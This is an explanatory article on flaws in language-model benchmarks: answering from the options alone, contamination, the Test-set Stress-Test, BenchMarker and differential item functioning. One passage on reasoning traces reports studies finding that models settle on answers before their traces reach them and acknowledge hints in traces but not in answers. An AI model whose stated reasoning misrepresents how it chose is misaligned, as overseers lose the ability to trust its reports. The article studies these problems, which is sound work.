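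Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, without the question, passage or image. They trained it on a benchmark's training questions where these existed and otherwise on a random half of the test, then scored it on questions not used in training. The last column of the table, F, applies the same correction for guessing as for the SAT studies.

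| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Choices-only accuracy after training | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |

A model that saw neither the image nor the question answered half of MMMU-Pro's ten-option items correctly, even though the benchmark is meant to test visual understanding and the first step in building it was to remove questions that text-only models could answer.

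The same Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone when it was only prompted, and 41% after training. The effect of training was even clearer on GoldenSwag, which other researchers had created as a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday situations. Prompted models that saw only the options did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model did better. The cleaning had removed patterns that models were already using and left many others that a model could learn.

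Some of the patterns are easy to see. One MMLU-Pro item asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands. Nine of the ten options end in the unit J/K, and the key is 0 with no unit. The trained model chose the key without seeing the question. A much larger model, Gemma 3 (27B), was given the question, but it calculated the entropy change of the gas alone and chose the wrong option closest to its result. In a biology item, the key lists six cell components and the other options list no more than three, the same flaw as in the New England item.

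Using a language model to write the wrong options may make questions easier to answer from the choices alone. MMLU-Pro extended many of MMLU's questions from four options to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the new ones. This lowered the chance rate by 15 points, but choices-only accuracy rose from 39% to 41%. It reached 61% on a version of MMLU in which a language model had written all the questions and options. These benchmarks differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A likely explanation is that options from one source share a style, which makes a correct answer from another source stand out.

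F is a safer estimate than accuracy of the share of items that a model can solve without the question, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Chandak and colleagues call their accuracies a lower bound on that share, which is a little too strong, but they are right that a stronger classifier might find more. When they repeated the test with DeBERTa, an older and smaller model, it did about as well on MMLU and HellaSwag but learned nothing on the ten-option benchmarks, so someone who had used only DeBERTa might have concluded that MMLU-Pro had no patterns in its options.

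Asadi and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they kept the questions but removed the images. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions before the experiment. No radiologist had studied 100,000 questions from the same source, which makes the comparison with radiologists less alarming. The result shows that the wording of ReXVQA questions predicts their answers very well, and that a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

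### The Test-set Stress-Test

Training on a benchmark's own questions raises accuracy without the evidence, but the total still mixes what the model learned from those questions with what it knew before. Brown and colleagues separate the two with a method they call the Test-set Stress-Test. They intend it for benchmark designers to use before they release a benchmark of images or videos. It has five steps:

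1. Divide the benchmark's items at random into five equal parts, called folds.
2. Train a text-only model (they use Qwen2-7B) on the questions, options and keys in four of the folds, without any images.
3. Give it the items in the fifth fold, which it has not seen, and record a score for each. For a multiple-choice item, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the key. For a numerical item, it is a measure of how close the model's answer comes.
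4. Repeat the training from scratch with each of the other folds held out in turn, until every item has a score from a model that did not train on it.
5. Score the same items with the untrained model and subtract.

In an invented example, one item is "How many chairs are in the room?" and the key is 2. The untrained model assigns the key a probability of 0.25. After training on the other folds, where most counting questions have the answer 2, it assigns 0.70. Another item pairs a painting with the question "Which artist painted the Sistine Chapel ceiling?" The model assigns the key 0.95 both before and after training. Subtracting the probability before training from the probability after it gives 0.45 for the chairs and zero for the ceiling. A designer who looked only at the final scores would flag both items and miss this difference.

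Brown and colleagues call these statistical and knowledge-based shortcuts. A statistical shortcut comes from regularities in the benchmark's own questions and answers, so in the terms used here it exploits an artifact. A knowledge-based shortcut comes from what the model learned in its original training. Their results for five benchmarks, in percent and with gains calculated before rounding, were:

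| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains are the ones whose makers generated questions from templates. VSI-Bench tests models on videos of indoor scenes, with questions such as how many tables a room contains or how long an object is. More than half of its counting questions have the answer 2. Answers about an object's size are also predictable because dishwashers, for instance, are all about the same size. In CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them, while bookcases are never the closer object in the 42 that mention them. A model trained on four fifths of such a benchmark can use these patterns to help answer the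 remaining fifth.

MMMU, from which MMMU-Pro derives, consists of separate college-level questions. Learning the answer to an art history question does not help with one about circuits, so training on the other folds adds almost nothing. Yet GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions right without the images. Since the benchmark has few patterns to learn, Brown and colleagues attribute most of this success to prior knowledge. They also compared three sizes of one model family. Without images, the larger models did better on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench, as one would expect if knowledge helps on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench.

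A prompted test can miss this difference. The untrained model scored 24.2% on MMStar, which was designed to require images, and 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Both scores are close to guessing, so both sets of questions would have passed the test. After training, the model's score rose by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

On MMMU, training lowered the score by 0.7 points when measured by the probability assigned to the correct answer, but raised it by 5.4 points when measured by the share of right answers. MMMU also provided only 847 multiple-choice questions to learn from, compared with 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench. A larger model or more questions might reveal patterns that Qwen2-7B missed, and Brown and colleagues treat a small gain as a lower bound. The large gains are more reliable. Several VSI-Bench questions can concern the same room,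 so a model might have learned about a room in one fold and used that in another. But when Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a room in the same fold, the gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. On CV-Bench, the gain varied between about 13 and 18 points from run to run.

The subtraction isolates what a model can learn from the benchmark, but the untrained score still combines prior knowledge, testwiseness and contamination, meaning benchmark questions seen in the model's original training. Testwiseness can be present before the model sees any MMMU question, because a model trained on thousands of exams may already favour the longest option. MMMU is public, so part of GPT-4o's 52.3% could come from contamination, and the Test-set Stress-Test cannot show whether it does.

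The line between knowledge and statistics is also not always sharp. Most people could estimate the height of a refrigerator without a video, and so can a language model. Training on other size questions may mainly teach the model to put that knowledge into the expected form. Brown and colleagues had a similar problem on CV-Bench, where the untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter. They gave such answers credit at the chance rate. If they had marked them wrong, the gain from training would have been about 18 points instead of 13, and some of it would have come only from learning to answer with a letter.

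Statistical shortcuts matter even when developers don't train on the test set, because they do train on similar questions. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that accepts video, on 10,000 new questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but different scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points, from 36.7% to 57.1%. When they tested the model without the video, before and after training, its score rose by 18.8 points, so most of the improvement may not reflect better spatial understanding.

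## Does a right answer without the evidence show that the question is flawed?

Researchers usually treat a correct answer given without the evidence as a sign of a flawed question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) describe the usual reasoning that a model is probably exploiting artifacts if it does better than guessing when it sees only the answer options. This reasoning makes sense as a judgment about the question.

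A model that can answer correctly without the evidence may still use the evidence when it has it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on the premise-and-hypothesis task from the 2018 studies. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on a standard dataset. It got 91% of the test items right with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They then took items that were likely to contain artifacts and rewrote the premises so that the correct answer changed. For the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, they changed the setting in the premise from a green field to the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa gave the new correct answer 76–90% of the time for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% when the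 answer changed from "neither" to "implies".

Balepur and Rudinger (2024) came to a similar conclusion about 12 larger models in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* They used 820 commonsense questions that would expose a model relying on the options alone, and found no such reliance when the models also saw the question. A model can therefore deserve most of its score on a benchmark even if many of the questions have shortcuts. But these results are about models, and the questions may still be flawed. To judge the questions, we need to know how models find the answers without the evidence.

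### How models choose without the question

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger examined reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers, to address this question. They gave 12 models 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects. In one condition, the models saw only the options and an instruction to use any strategy necessary. All of them beat chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% of the ARC questions right, compared with about 25% from guessing. Reasoning before answering significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models had the question, but in only 15 when they did not.

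One of the researchers then sorted 180 ARC traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a version of Qwen3 by strategy. Half the traces came from right answers and half from wrong ones. A second researcher independently labelled 20 traces and agreed 93% of the time. In some traces, the model relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements, used patterns among the options or tried to guess the missing question. In one case the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. Trees were the only renewable option, so the model guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees.

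When a model guessed the question and chose the right option, its guess matched the meaning of the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%. In the 2024 study by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, Llama 2 (70B) matched the original in 42% of 43 successful ARC cases. Newer models seem to be much better at guessing the question, though the procedures differed. The traces also suggest that shallow cues are not the main way models reach the right answer. On ARC, a trace that used a shallow cue had about half the odds of ending in the right answer, while on MMLU no strategy made a significant difference.

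Balepur, Desai and Rudinger conclude that a right answer without the question does not always indicate a flaw, because some of these strategies use the skills that the question is supposed to test. This is the strongest challenge to the usual view, but the gap between 83% and 9% supports their conclusion less than it appears to. A model that guesses the right question on a school science test will nearly always know the answer, so we would expect most successes to contain a good guess. The model may also have chosen an option first and then made up a question to fit it. Noticing that trees are the odd one out and guessing that the question is about renewable resources are almost the same step. Traces in which the model tried to guess the question were also no more likely than others to end in the right answer.

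### Can we trust the traces?

All of this assumes that a trace reflects how the model made its choice. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested this assumption in three ways. Models mostly chose the same options with and without reasoning. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could identify from a trace which option the model had picked. They also altered 42 questions in obvious ways, for example by duplicating the right answer or replacing an option with "banana", and the models always either mentioned the change or switched to another answer.

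These checks are easy to pass. A justification the model made up after choosing would pass the first two, and a banana is much easier to notice and mention than a slight preference for longer options. Later work gives more reason for doubt. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that nine open models often settled on an answer internally before their traces reached it. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on maths problems paired with traces swapped in from unrelated problems. The models still solved 82% of problems like those in training but never wrote a valid trace.

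Traces have some effect on answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that three models included a particular element in over 99% of their normal responses, but this rate fell by 73 to 92 percentage points when researchers inserted hints into the traces. Traces can also reveal things that final answers omit. In *Lie to Me* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its traces but in none of its answers. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger call their traces "soft evidence", which seems about right, because the traces show that models can work out a missing question but not how much of their success comes from doing so.

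### Memory can look like inference

A model that saw an item in training might remember the question when it sees the options. Its guess would then match the original without any inference. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger say they cannot rule this out, although none of the guesses repeated a question word for word. The lack of exact matches is weak evidence against memorization, because a model can paraphrase what it remembers, and many of the questions are easy to find online. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, searched the web for samples from 12 benchmarks and found 38% of the ARC items and 45% of the MMLU items.

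In the 2024 study, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested memorization directly. They showed models a question with the right answer printed as all four options, or with the options left blank, and asked for the letter of the correct one. Only a model that had memorized the letter could do well, and the four models they tested scored close to the baseline. However, a model might have memorized the correct answer without its letter, which this test would not detect.

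In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that contamination is the main reason models can answer from the options alone. They tested 17 open models on six benchmarks. Shuffling the options barely changed accuracy, so the models were not relying on the position of the right answer. But when the researchers replaced the wrong options with wrong options from other questions in the same subject, accuracy fell sharply, with Qwen2-72B dropping from 48.8% to 35.3% on MMLU. The researchers took this as a hint that models had memorised particular sets of options.

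The drop is just as consistent with inference. If we replace oil, coal and aluminium with options from three unrelated questions, trees no longer stand out, and the question can't be worked out from the options.

Their better evidence comes from deliberately training models on test items. As they leaked more items from three benchmarks, the models' accuracy from the options alone rose, with correlations above 0.92. They also trained Llama 2 (7B) on 15 MMLU subjects and kept 15 others as a control. Its accuracy from the options alone rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on the leaked subjects, but only from 27.7% to 36.5% on the control subjects. A similar experiment on CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark, raised accuracy by 30 points on the leaked subjects and by 2 on the others. If the models had mainly learned general patterns in the options, accuracy on the control subjects should have risen much more.

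This shows that a leak can let a model answer correctly without the question, but not that leaks explain most such answers from released models. HellaSwag is a counterexample, because the web search in *BenchMarker* found almost none of its items online, yet the small model that Chandak and colleagues trained could answer most of its unseen questions from the options alone.

Cao and colleagues also used their finding to build a leak detector. It shuffles an item's options four times and flags the item if the model picks the right answer at least twice without seeing the question. The detector caught 85% of the leaked items in their test, and 76% of the items it flagged had leaked. But the leaked items all came from HellaSwag and the clean ones from MMLU, so the detector may partly have been distinguishing between the two benchmarks. Random guessing would get at least two of the four right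 26% of the time, which is about the share of clean items that the detector wrongly flagged.

A better way to expose memory is to change an item so that the remembered answer is wrong. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports such a test with nine models. The more closely a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve an altered version. A tester can do the same with a multiple-choice item by rewriting the question so that a different option is correct. If a model given the new question still picks the old answer, it is relying on memory or on the options.

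### When is a clever guess acceptable?

If a model does work out the missing question, whether that is a problem depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. To choose trees, the model had to know which resources are renewable, and ARC is supposed to test that kind of knowledge. A model that knows enough to reconstruct the question almost certainly knows enough to answer it in the normal test, so its score is not inflated. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger also looked at traces from the normal test and found that models usually mentioned shallow cues only after they had solved the question.

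The same defence does not work for a reading test. Students who answered the SAT's questions without the passages may have reasoned well, as the test's defenders argued, but that does not show they could understand the passages.

Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, leave this decision to test designers and offer them a way to find the items concerned. They train a model to answer reading questions without the passages and calculate the effective number of options, N, from the probabilities p that it assigns to the options:

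N = 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

H is the entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. If the model gives all four options the same probability, each p is 0.25, H is 2 and N is 4. If it gives the key of the New England item a probability of 0.85 and each other option 0.05, H is about 0.85 and N is about 1.8. The item then effectively has fewer than two options, even without the passage.

Items with a low N were also easy for people to answer without the passages. Three graduate students got 92% right on the 100 items with the lowest N, compared with 32% on the 100 with the highest. The model's ability also carried over to another benchmark. After training on English exams for Chinese students, it scored 54% on a different set of reading questions, again without passages, when chance was 25%. Liusie and colleagues attribute this to general knowledge and to wrong options that are easy to rule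 out. For instance, one question asks for the name of Mina's sister and offers David as an option. Whether it matters that pupils can rule out David depends on what the exam is for.

### BenchMarker's compromise

BenchMarker, a toolkit built by Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, is meant to separate harmful shortcuts from reasonable inference. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are each given only the options, and each chooses an answer and guesses the missing question. GPT-5 then judges whether each guess matches the real question. BenchMarker flags the item as having a shortcut if, by majority vote among the three models, the chosen answer is right but the guessed question does not match. The standard for a match is fairly generous, since a guess counts if someone who knew its answer could probably answer the original. BenchMarker also searches the web for each item and checks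 the item for 19 kinds of writing error. Some of these errors were more common in repaired benchmarks than in the originals.

The GPT-5 judge agreed with human labels on 82% of 271 items, while calling every item sound would have agreed on 64%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 84% of a sample of 50 items, so the judge is about as reliable as a person. But the humans judged only whether the guessed question matched the real one, so their labels do not show whether a mismatch means that the options contain an artifact.

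The audit covered up to 1,000 items from each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Subject | Solved from options alone | Flagged as shortcut | Found online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 88% | 20% | 5% |
| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 84% | 14% | 0% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 83% | 6% | 47% |
| ARC | School science | 55% | 6% | 38% |
| SocialIQA | Social situations | 52% | 23% | 0% |
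| OpenBookQA | School science | 51% | 21% | 4% |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 49% | 9% | 45% |
| SAT | School maths | 38% | 21% | 24% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate subjects | 27% | 10% | 6% |
| AQuA | Maths problems | 22% | 20% | 17% |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | 14% | 4% | 6% |
| QASC | School science | 13% | 4% | 6% |

On average, the models solved 48% of the items in a benchmark from the options alone, but BenchMarker flagged only 13%. Counting every question solved this way as flawed, as is usual, would therefore reject almost four times as many questions as BenchMarker does. The lower figure may not be right, though, because BenchMarker can flag sound questions and miss flawed ones.

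Not necessarily, because a right answer without the evidence can be a lucky guess. AQuA questions have five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. The models got 22% right, and BenchMarker flagged nearly all of the questions they answered correctly, though many of these probably have no shortcut. The share of questions flagged also depends on which models are used. BenchMarker would have flagged 31% of HellaSwag with GPT-5 alone and 12% with Gemini alone.

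It can also clear items that do have a shortcut. The model gives its answer first and the guessed question last, so it can easily pick the odd one out and then invent a question to fit. A model that remembers the item will also produce a matching question. TruthfulQA, MMLU and ARC had the most items online and were among the four benchmarks where BenchMarker cleared the largest share of the solved items. This may be because well-known questions are easier to guess, but a matching question should not be enough to clear an item that is on the web.

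If models were using the flagged shortcuts in the normal test, we might expect them to score higher on flagged items than on the rest. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues pooled all the benchmarks and found that ten models averaged 77% on both groups. Removing the flagged items also left the models' ranking unchanged. The models did score higher on items that could be solved from the options alone (85%) than on the others (69%). Part of that gap must come from knowledge, because a model that knows a subject well will do better both with and without the question.

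### Interpreting the results for a single item

A model's failure without the evidence does not prove that an item is sound either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) presents datasets built with a trivial pattern visible only in the complete item. Models that saw part of the item failed, while a model that saw all of it could use the pattern to get a perfect score without doing the intended task.

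The table therefore gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of results, along with a check that could change the diagnosis.

| Result | Most likely explanation | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds with the evidence and fails without it | The item needs its evidence | Change the evidence so that another option is correct |
| The model succeeds without the evidence once, but not when the tester repeats the test | A lucky guess | Repeat with the options in a different order |
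| The model keeps succeeding from the options, but its guessed question is wrong | An artifact in the options | Rewrite the option that stands out |
| The guessed question is right, and the item is not online | Inference from knowledge, which may be acceptable in a knowledge test but not in a test of reading or vision | Ask whether the item's construct includes that knowledge |
| The guessed question is right, and the item is online | Memory or inference | Test a model whose training ended before the item appeared |
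| The model keeps its old answer after the tester changes the question or evidence | Memory or reliance on the options | Replace the wrong options as well |
| People also succeed without the evidence | Common knowledge or an obvious cue | Ask them how they chose |

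## How does differential item functioning flag suspect questions?

One way to tell memory from inference is to test a model whose training ended before the item appeared. If it fails where newer models succeed, the newer models may have been trained on the item, or the older model may just be weaker. Exam boards face a similar problem when they compare groups of people. They address it with differential item functioning analysis, which uses only the existing response matrix and doesn't require rerunning the test.

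Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when test-takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. Analysts usually look for it to check that a test is fair. For example, a maths item with long, difficult sentences may be harder for second-language speakers than for native speakers who are just as good at maths. Analysts compare a focal group with a baseline, called the reference group. To look for a leak, they could use models trained before the item was published as the reference group and models trained afterwards as the focal group.

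### Matching on ability

Suppose 55% of the earlier models and 80% of the later ones get the New England item right. The item may have leaked, or the later models may be better readers. To help tell which, the analyst compares only earlier and later models that do about equally well on the rest of the test.

Analysts usually measure ability by the rest score, the number of right answers on every item except the one being tested. Leaving that item out prevents a leaked answer to it from raising the score used for matching. The analyst then divides the test-takers into strata with similar rest scores and compares the groups within each stratum.

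DIF is uniform if one group's advantage is the same at every level of ability, and non-uniform if the advantage grows, shrinks or changes direction as ability rises. The advantage is usually measured in odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones.

### The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio

The most common test, named after the statisticians Mantel and Haenszel, combines the strata into one number. In this invented case, 40 earlier and 40 later models answer the New England item, and the analyst splits them into two strata:

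| Stratum | Earlier, right (A) | Earlier, wrong (B) | Later, right (C) | Later, wrong (D) | Total (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rest score | 8 | 12 | 14 | 6 | 40 |
| High rest score | 14 | 6 | 18 | 2 | 40 |

The common odds ratio is

α = Σ(A·D/N) / Σ(B·C/N)

where Σ means adding up the strata. The top of the fraction is 8 × 6/40 + 14 × 2/40 = 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9. The bottom is 12 × 14/40 + 6 × 18/40 = 4.2 + 2.7 = 6.9. So α = 1.9/6.9, or about 0.28. If the item worked in the same way for both groups, α would be about 1. A value of 0.28 means that a later model's odds of a right answer are about 3.6 times those of an earlier model of similar ability.

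Testing organisations often convert α to another scale, which Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give as

MH D-DIF = −2.35 ln(α)

Zero means no difference, and a positive value favours the focal group. Here the result is about +3.0. Analysts then put each item in one of three categories:

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| A, negligible | The absolute value is below 1, or not significantly different from 0 |
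| B, intermediate | Neither A nor C |
| C, large | The absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1 |

Our item's value is twice the minimum for category C, which is a large effect, and it favours the later models. But with only 80 models, the standard error is about 1.26, so the value is not quite significantly greater than 1 and the item is a B under the full rule. With twice as many models and the same proportions, it would be a C.

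### Logistic regression and non-uniform DIF

A single odds ratio can hide non-uniform DIF. Suppose the high stratum reversed the low stratum's pattern, with 14 of 20 earlier models answering correctly but only 8 of 20 later ones. Both sums would then add 1.2 and 4.2, so α would be exactly 1 and the test would miss two large differences in opposite directions.

Logistic regression can detect this pattern. It models the log-odds of a right answer as

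ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

where R is the rest score and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The analyst fits the formula with ability alone, then adds the group term, then the interaction between group and ability. If the group term improves the fit, there is uniform DIF, and if the interaction improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform. In our original case, the later models' odds are 3.5 times as high in the low stratum and 3.9 times as high in the high one. That is almost uniform, so β₃ would be close to zero.

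A leak need not produce uniform DIF. Suppose a later model has memorized the answer with probability m and otherwise has the same chance P of answering correctly as without the leak. Its overall chance of answering correctly is then P + (1 − P)m. If m is 0.5, a weak model's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and its odds increase sixfold. A strong model's chance rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and its odds slightly more than double. The leak helps both weak and strong models, so the Mantel–Haenszel test can still detect it, but the effect will be smaller for strong models.

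### Chatbots compared with students

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which exam questions are most vulnerable to students cheating with AI. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, they used both statistical tests with students as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group. They had answers from 931 students to a 22-item chemistry test and from more than 4,800 people to the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam.

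The chatbots were an older and a newer model from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each model received the exam as a PDF 20 times, in separate sessions, which gave 120 sets of answers. Zeinfeld and colleagues removed human test-takers whose ability fell outside the chatbots' range, because there were no chatbots of similar ability to compare them with.

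The Mantel–Haenszel test flagged an item if the result was statistically significant and the effect was at least intermediate. The researchers' cut-offs for effect size were odds ratios of 1.5 and 2, close to those above. Logistic regression flagged an item if either DIF term was significant and the two terms together improved McFadden's R², a measure of fit, by at least 0.035.

| Exam | Items | Mantel–Haenszel flags | Logistic regression flags |
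|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 22 | 17 | 10 |
| University entrance | 40 | 29 | 10 |

These rates are high compared with those for school exams. Of the 42,176 school-exam items that Maeda and Lu used to study differences between boys and girls, only about 6% reached the threshold for intermediate DIF. Professional item writers had tried to keep such differences out of those items, but nobody had designed the chemistry test to work the same way for chatbots and students.

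Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false alarms by creating 50 placebo datasets for each exam, replacing the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen humans. Any item flagged in these datasets had to be a false alarm. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam, but on the chemistry test it flagged items 5, 9 and 10 in at least 8 of the 50 datasets each. On all three items, students who did well on the rest of the test were hardly more likely to be right than students who did badly. The researchers therefore recommend using logistic regression only on items whose scores have a correlation of at least 0.20 with scores on the rest of the test.

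They reject the Mantel–Haenszel test as too noisy, but their own placebo counts don't support this. With the real chatbots, the test flagged 29 items on the entrance exam, compared with an average of about 1.3 per placebo dataset, and 17 in chemistry, compared with an average of fewer than one. Random noise among independent test-takers cannot explain differences that large.

One likely explanation is that the placebo groups consisted of different people, while the chatbot group consisted of six models run 20 times each. If a model misreads a diagram once, it will probably misread it again. If two runs of one model have a correlation of ρ on an item, the 120 runs carry about as much information as 120 / (1 + 19ρ) independent test-takers, or about 11 when ρ = 0.5. A fairer placebo would draw six students and copy each one's answers 20 times, with some random variation. The other likely explanation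 is that chatbots and students really have different strengths.

### A reversed label

The study's summary of Mantel–Haenszel results lists eight chemistry items as favouring the chatbots and nine as favouring the students. But the chatbots did worse than the students on all eight items listed as favouring the chatbots, and better on all nine listed as favouring the students. For example, item 6 is listed as favouring the chatbots, but 91.8% of the students' answers were correct and only 47.9% of the chatbots' answers were.

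Matching on ability can reverse the direction of a difference, and the researchers cite items 6 and 7 as examples. However, it is very unlikely to have done so on all 17 items, because the two groups had similar averages, 71% for the students and 76% for the chatbots. The labels also conflict with the logistic regression, which flagged 20 items across the two exams, all in the opposite direction to the Mantel–Haenszel summary. The labels are almost certainly reversed, perhaps because the software swapped the two groups. This doesn't change which items were flagged, but items 6 and 7 no longer show that DIF can contradict a raw comparison.

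### What the experts thought

Two chemistry experts then tried to explain the logistic regression flags, whose labels agree with the raw scores. They discussed these eight items:

| Item | Students right | Chatbots right | Experts' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | Chatbots avoided the common mistake of thinking that salt is made of atoms rather than ions |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | Chatbots kept track of amounts and concentrations through several steps |
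| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | Chatbots applied conservation of matter to the whole system, not just the metal |
| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | Chatbots followed the rules for assigning oxidation states |
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | Chatbots had trouble with simplified pictures of particles in a solution |
| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% | The same as for item 6 |
| 14 | 82.7% | 45.8% | The volume given applied only to gases, and the calculation had several steps |
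| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | The words "measured under the same conditions" implied a shortcut for comparing gases |

Trouble with pictures is a plausible explanation, particularly for the older models. The need for several steps is a weaker one, because item 16 also has several steps and the chatbots did much better on it than the students. The experts knew which group each item favoured and did not look at unflagged items for comparison, so they may have found reasons that would fit other items just as well.

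The older and newer chatbots' scores also formed separate clusters, so the low strata contained mostly older models and the high strata mostly newer ones. Half of the 20 items flagged by logistic regression had non-uniform DIF, some of which may reflect differences between model generations. Zeinfeld and colleagues report that their method also worked on the older models alone. They add that the newer models may have seen some of the questions in training, which would make an item seem to favour chatbots because they could answer it from memory, without the intended evidence.

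### When one score combines several abilities

All of these comparisons assume that the rest score measures the same thing in both groups. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues against giving AI models human tests, define it as

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the answer to an item, ξ is the construct, g is the group and F is the distribution of answers. Once we know a test-taker's level on the construct, knowing their group should not change our prediction of their answer. An item with DIF violates this condition.

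Sühr and colleagues argue that we can't assume invariance even between language models, because developers train them on different data and for different purposes. MMLU, for example, has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, so additional training in law can raise a model's total score without making it better at chemistry. Two models with the same total score can then have very different chances of answering a chemistry question correctly, even if neither has seen it.

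Such differences are easy to find. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* describes two 70-billion-parameter models that differ by only seven right answers on the 5,761 items of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. One model does better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. If we matched the models on total score, items from both tasks could appear to have DIF.

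In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 items from HarmBench, a safety benchmark where a model passes by refusing a harmful request. After matching the models on their overall tendency to refuse, the Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 13 items for differential item functioning (DIF) and logistic regression flagged 17. To limit false alarms, they simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF and flagged an item only if its result exceeded every item's result in 95% of the simulations.

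HarmBench contains three kinds of item: direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each kind and matched models on that ability, the number of flagged items fell from 13 to 1 and from 17 to 2. The copyright items differed most clearly from the others, probably because a model can only reproduce song lyrics if it has memorised them. An analysis by the research institute Ai2 also found that these items have much less to do with safety than HarmBench's other questions.

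The first set of flags may therefore have come mostly from combining several abilities into one score. But Stewart and colleagues point out that separate scores can also hide real differences. If one developer's models have learned to refuse a certain kind of request, the difference will appear in a score based only on such requests, not in flags on individual questions. The groups were also small, and models from one developer share much of their training.

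Their comparison between closed models and models with public weights shows why matching on ability is worthwhile. The closed models passed 78% of the items on average and the others 51%, but neither test flagged any items. Two groups can have very different pass rates without DIF if the gap is roughly what their abilities would predict.

The problem is worse for an analyst who combines several safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation between models on their eight benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. Strictness about refusing was almost unrelated to truthfulness, so total safety scores would be a poor basis for matching models when testing a truthfulness question.

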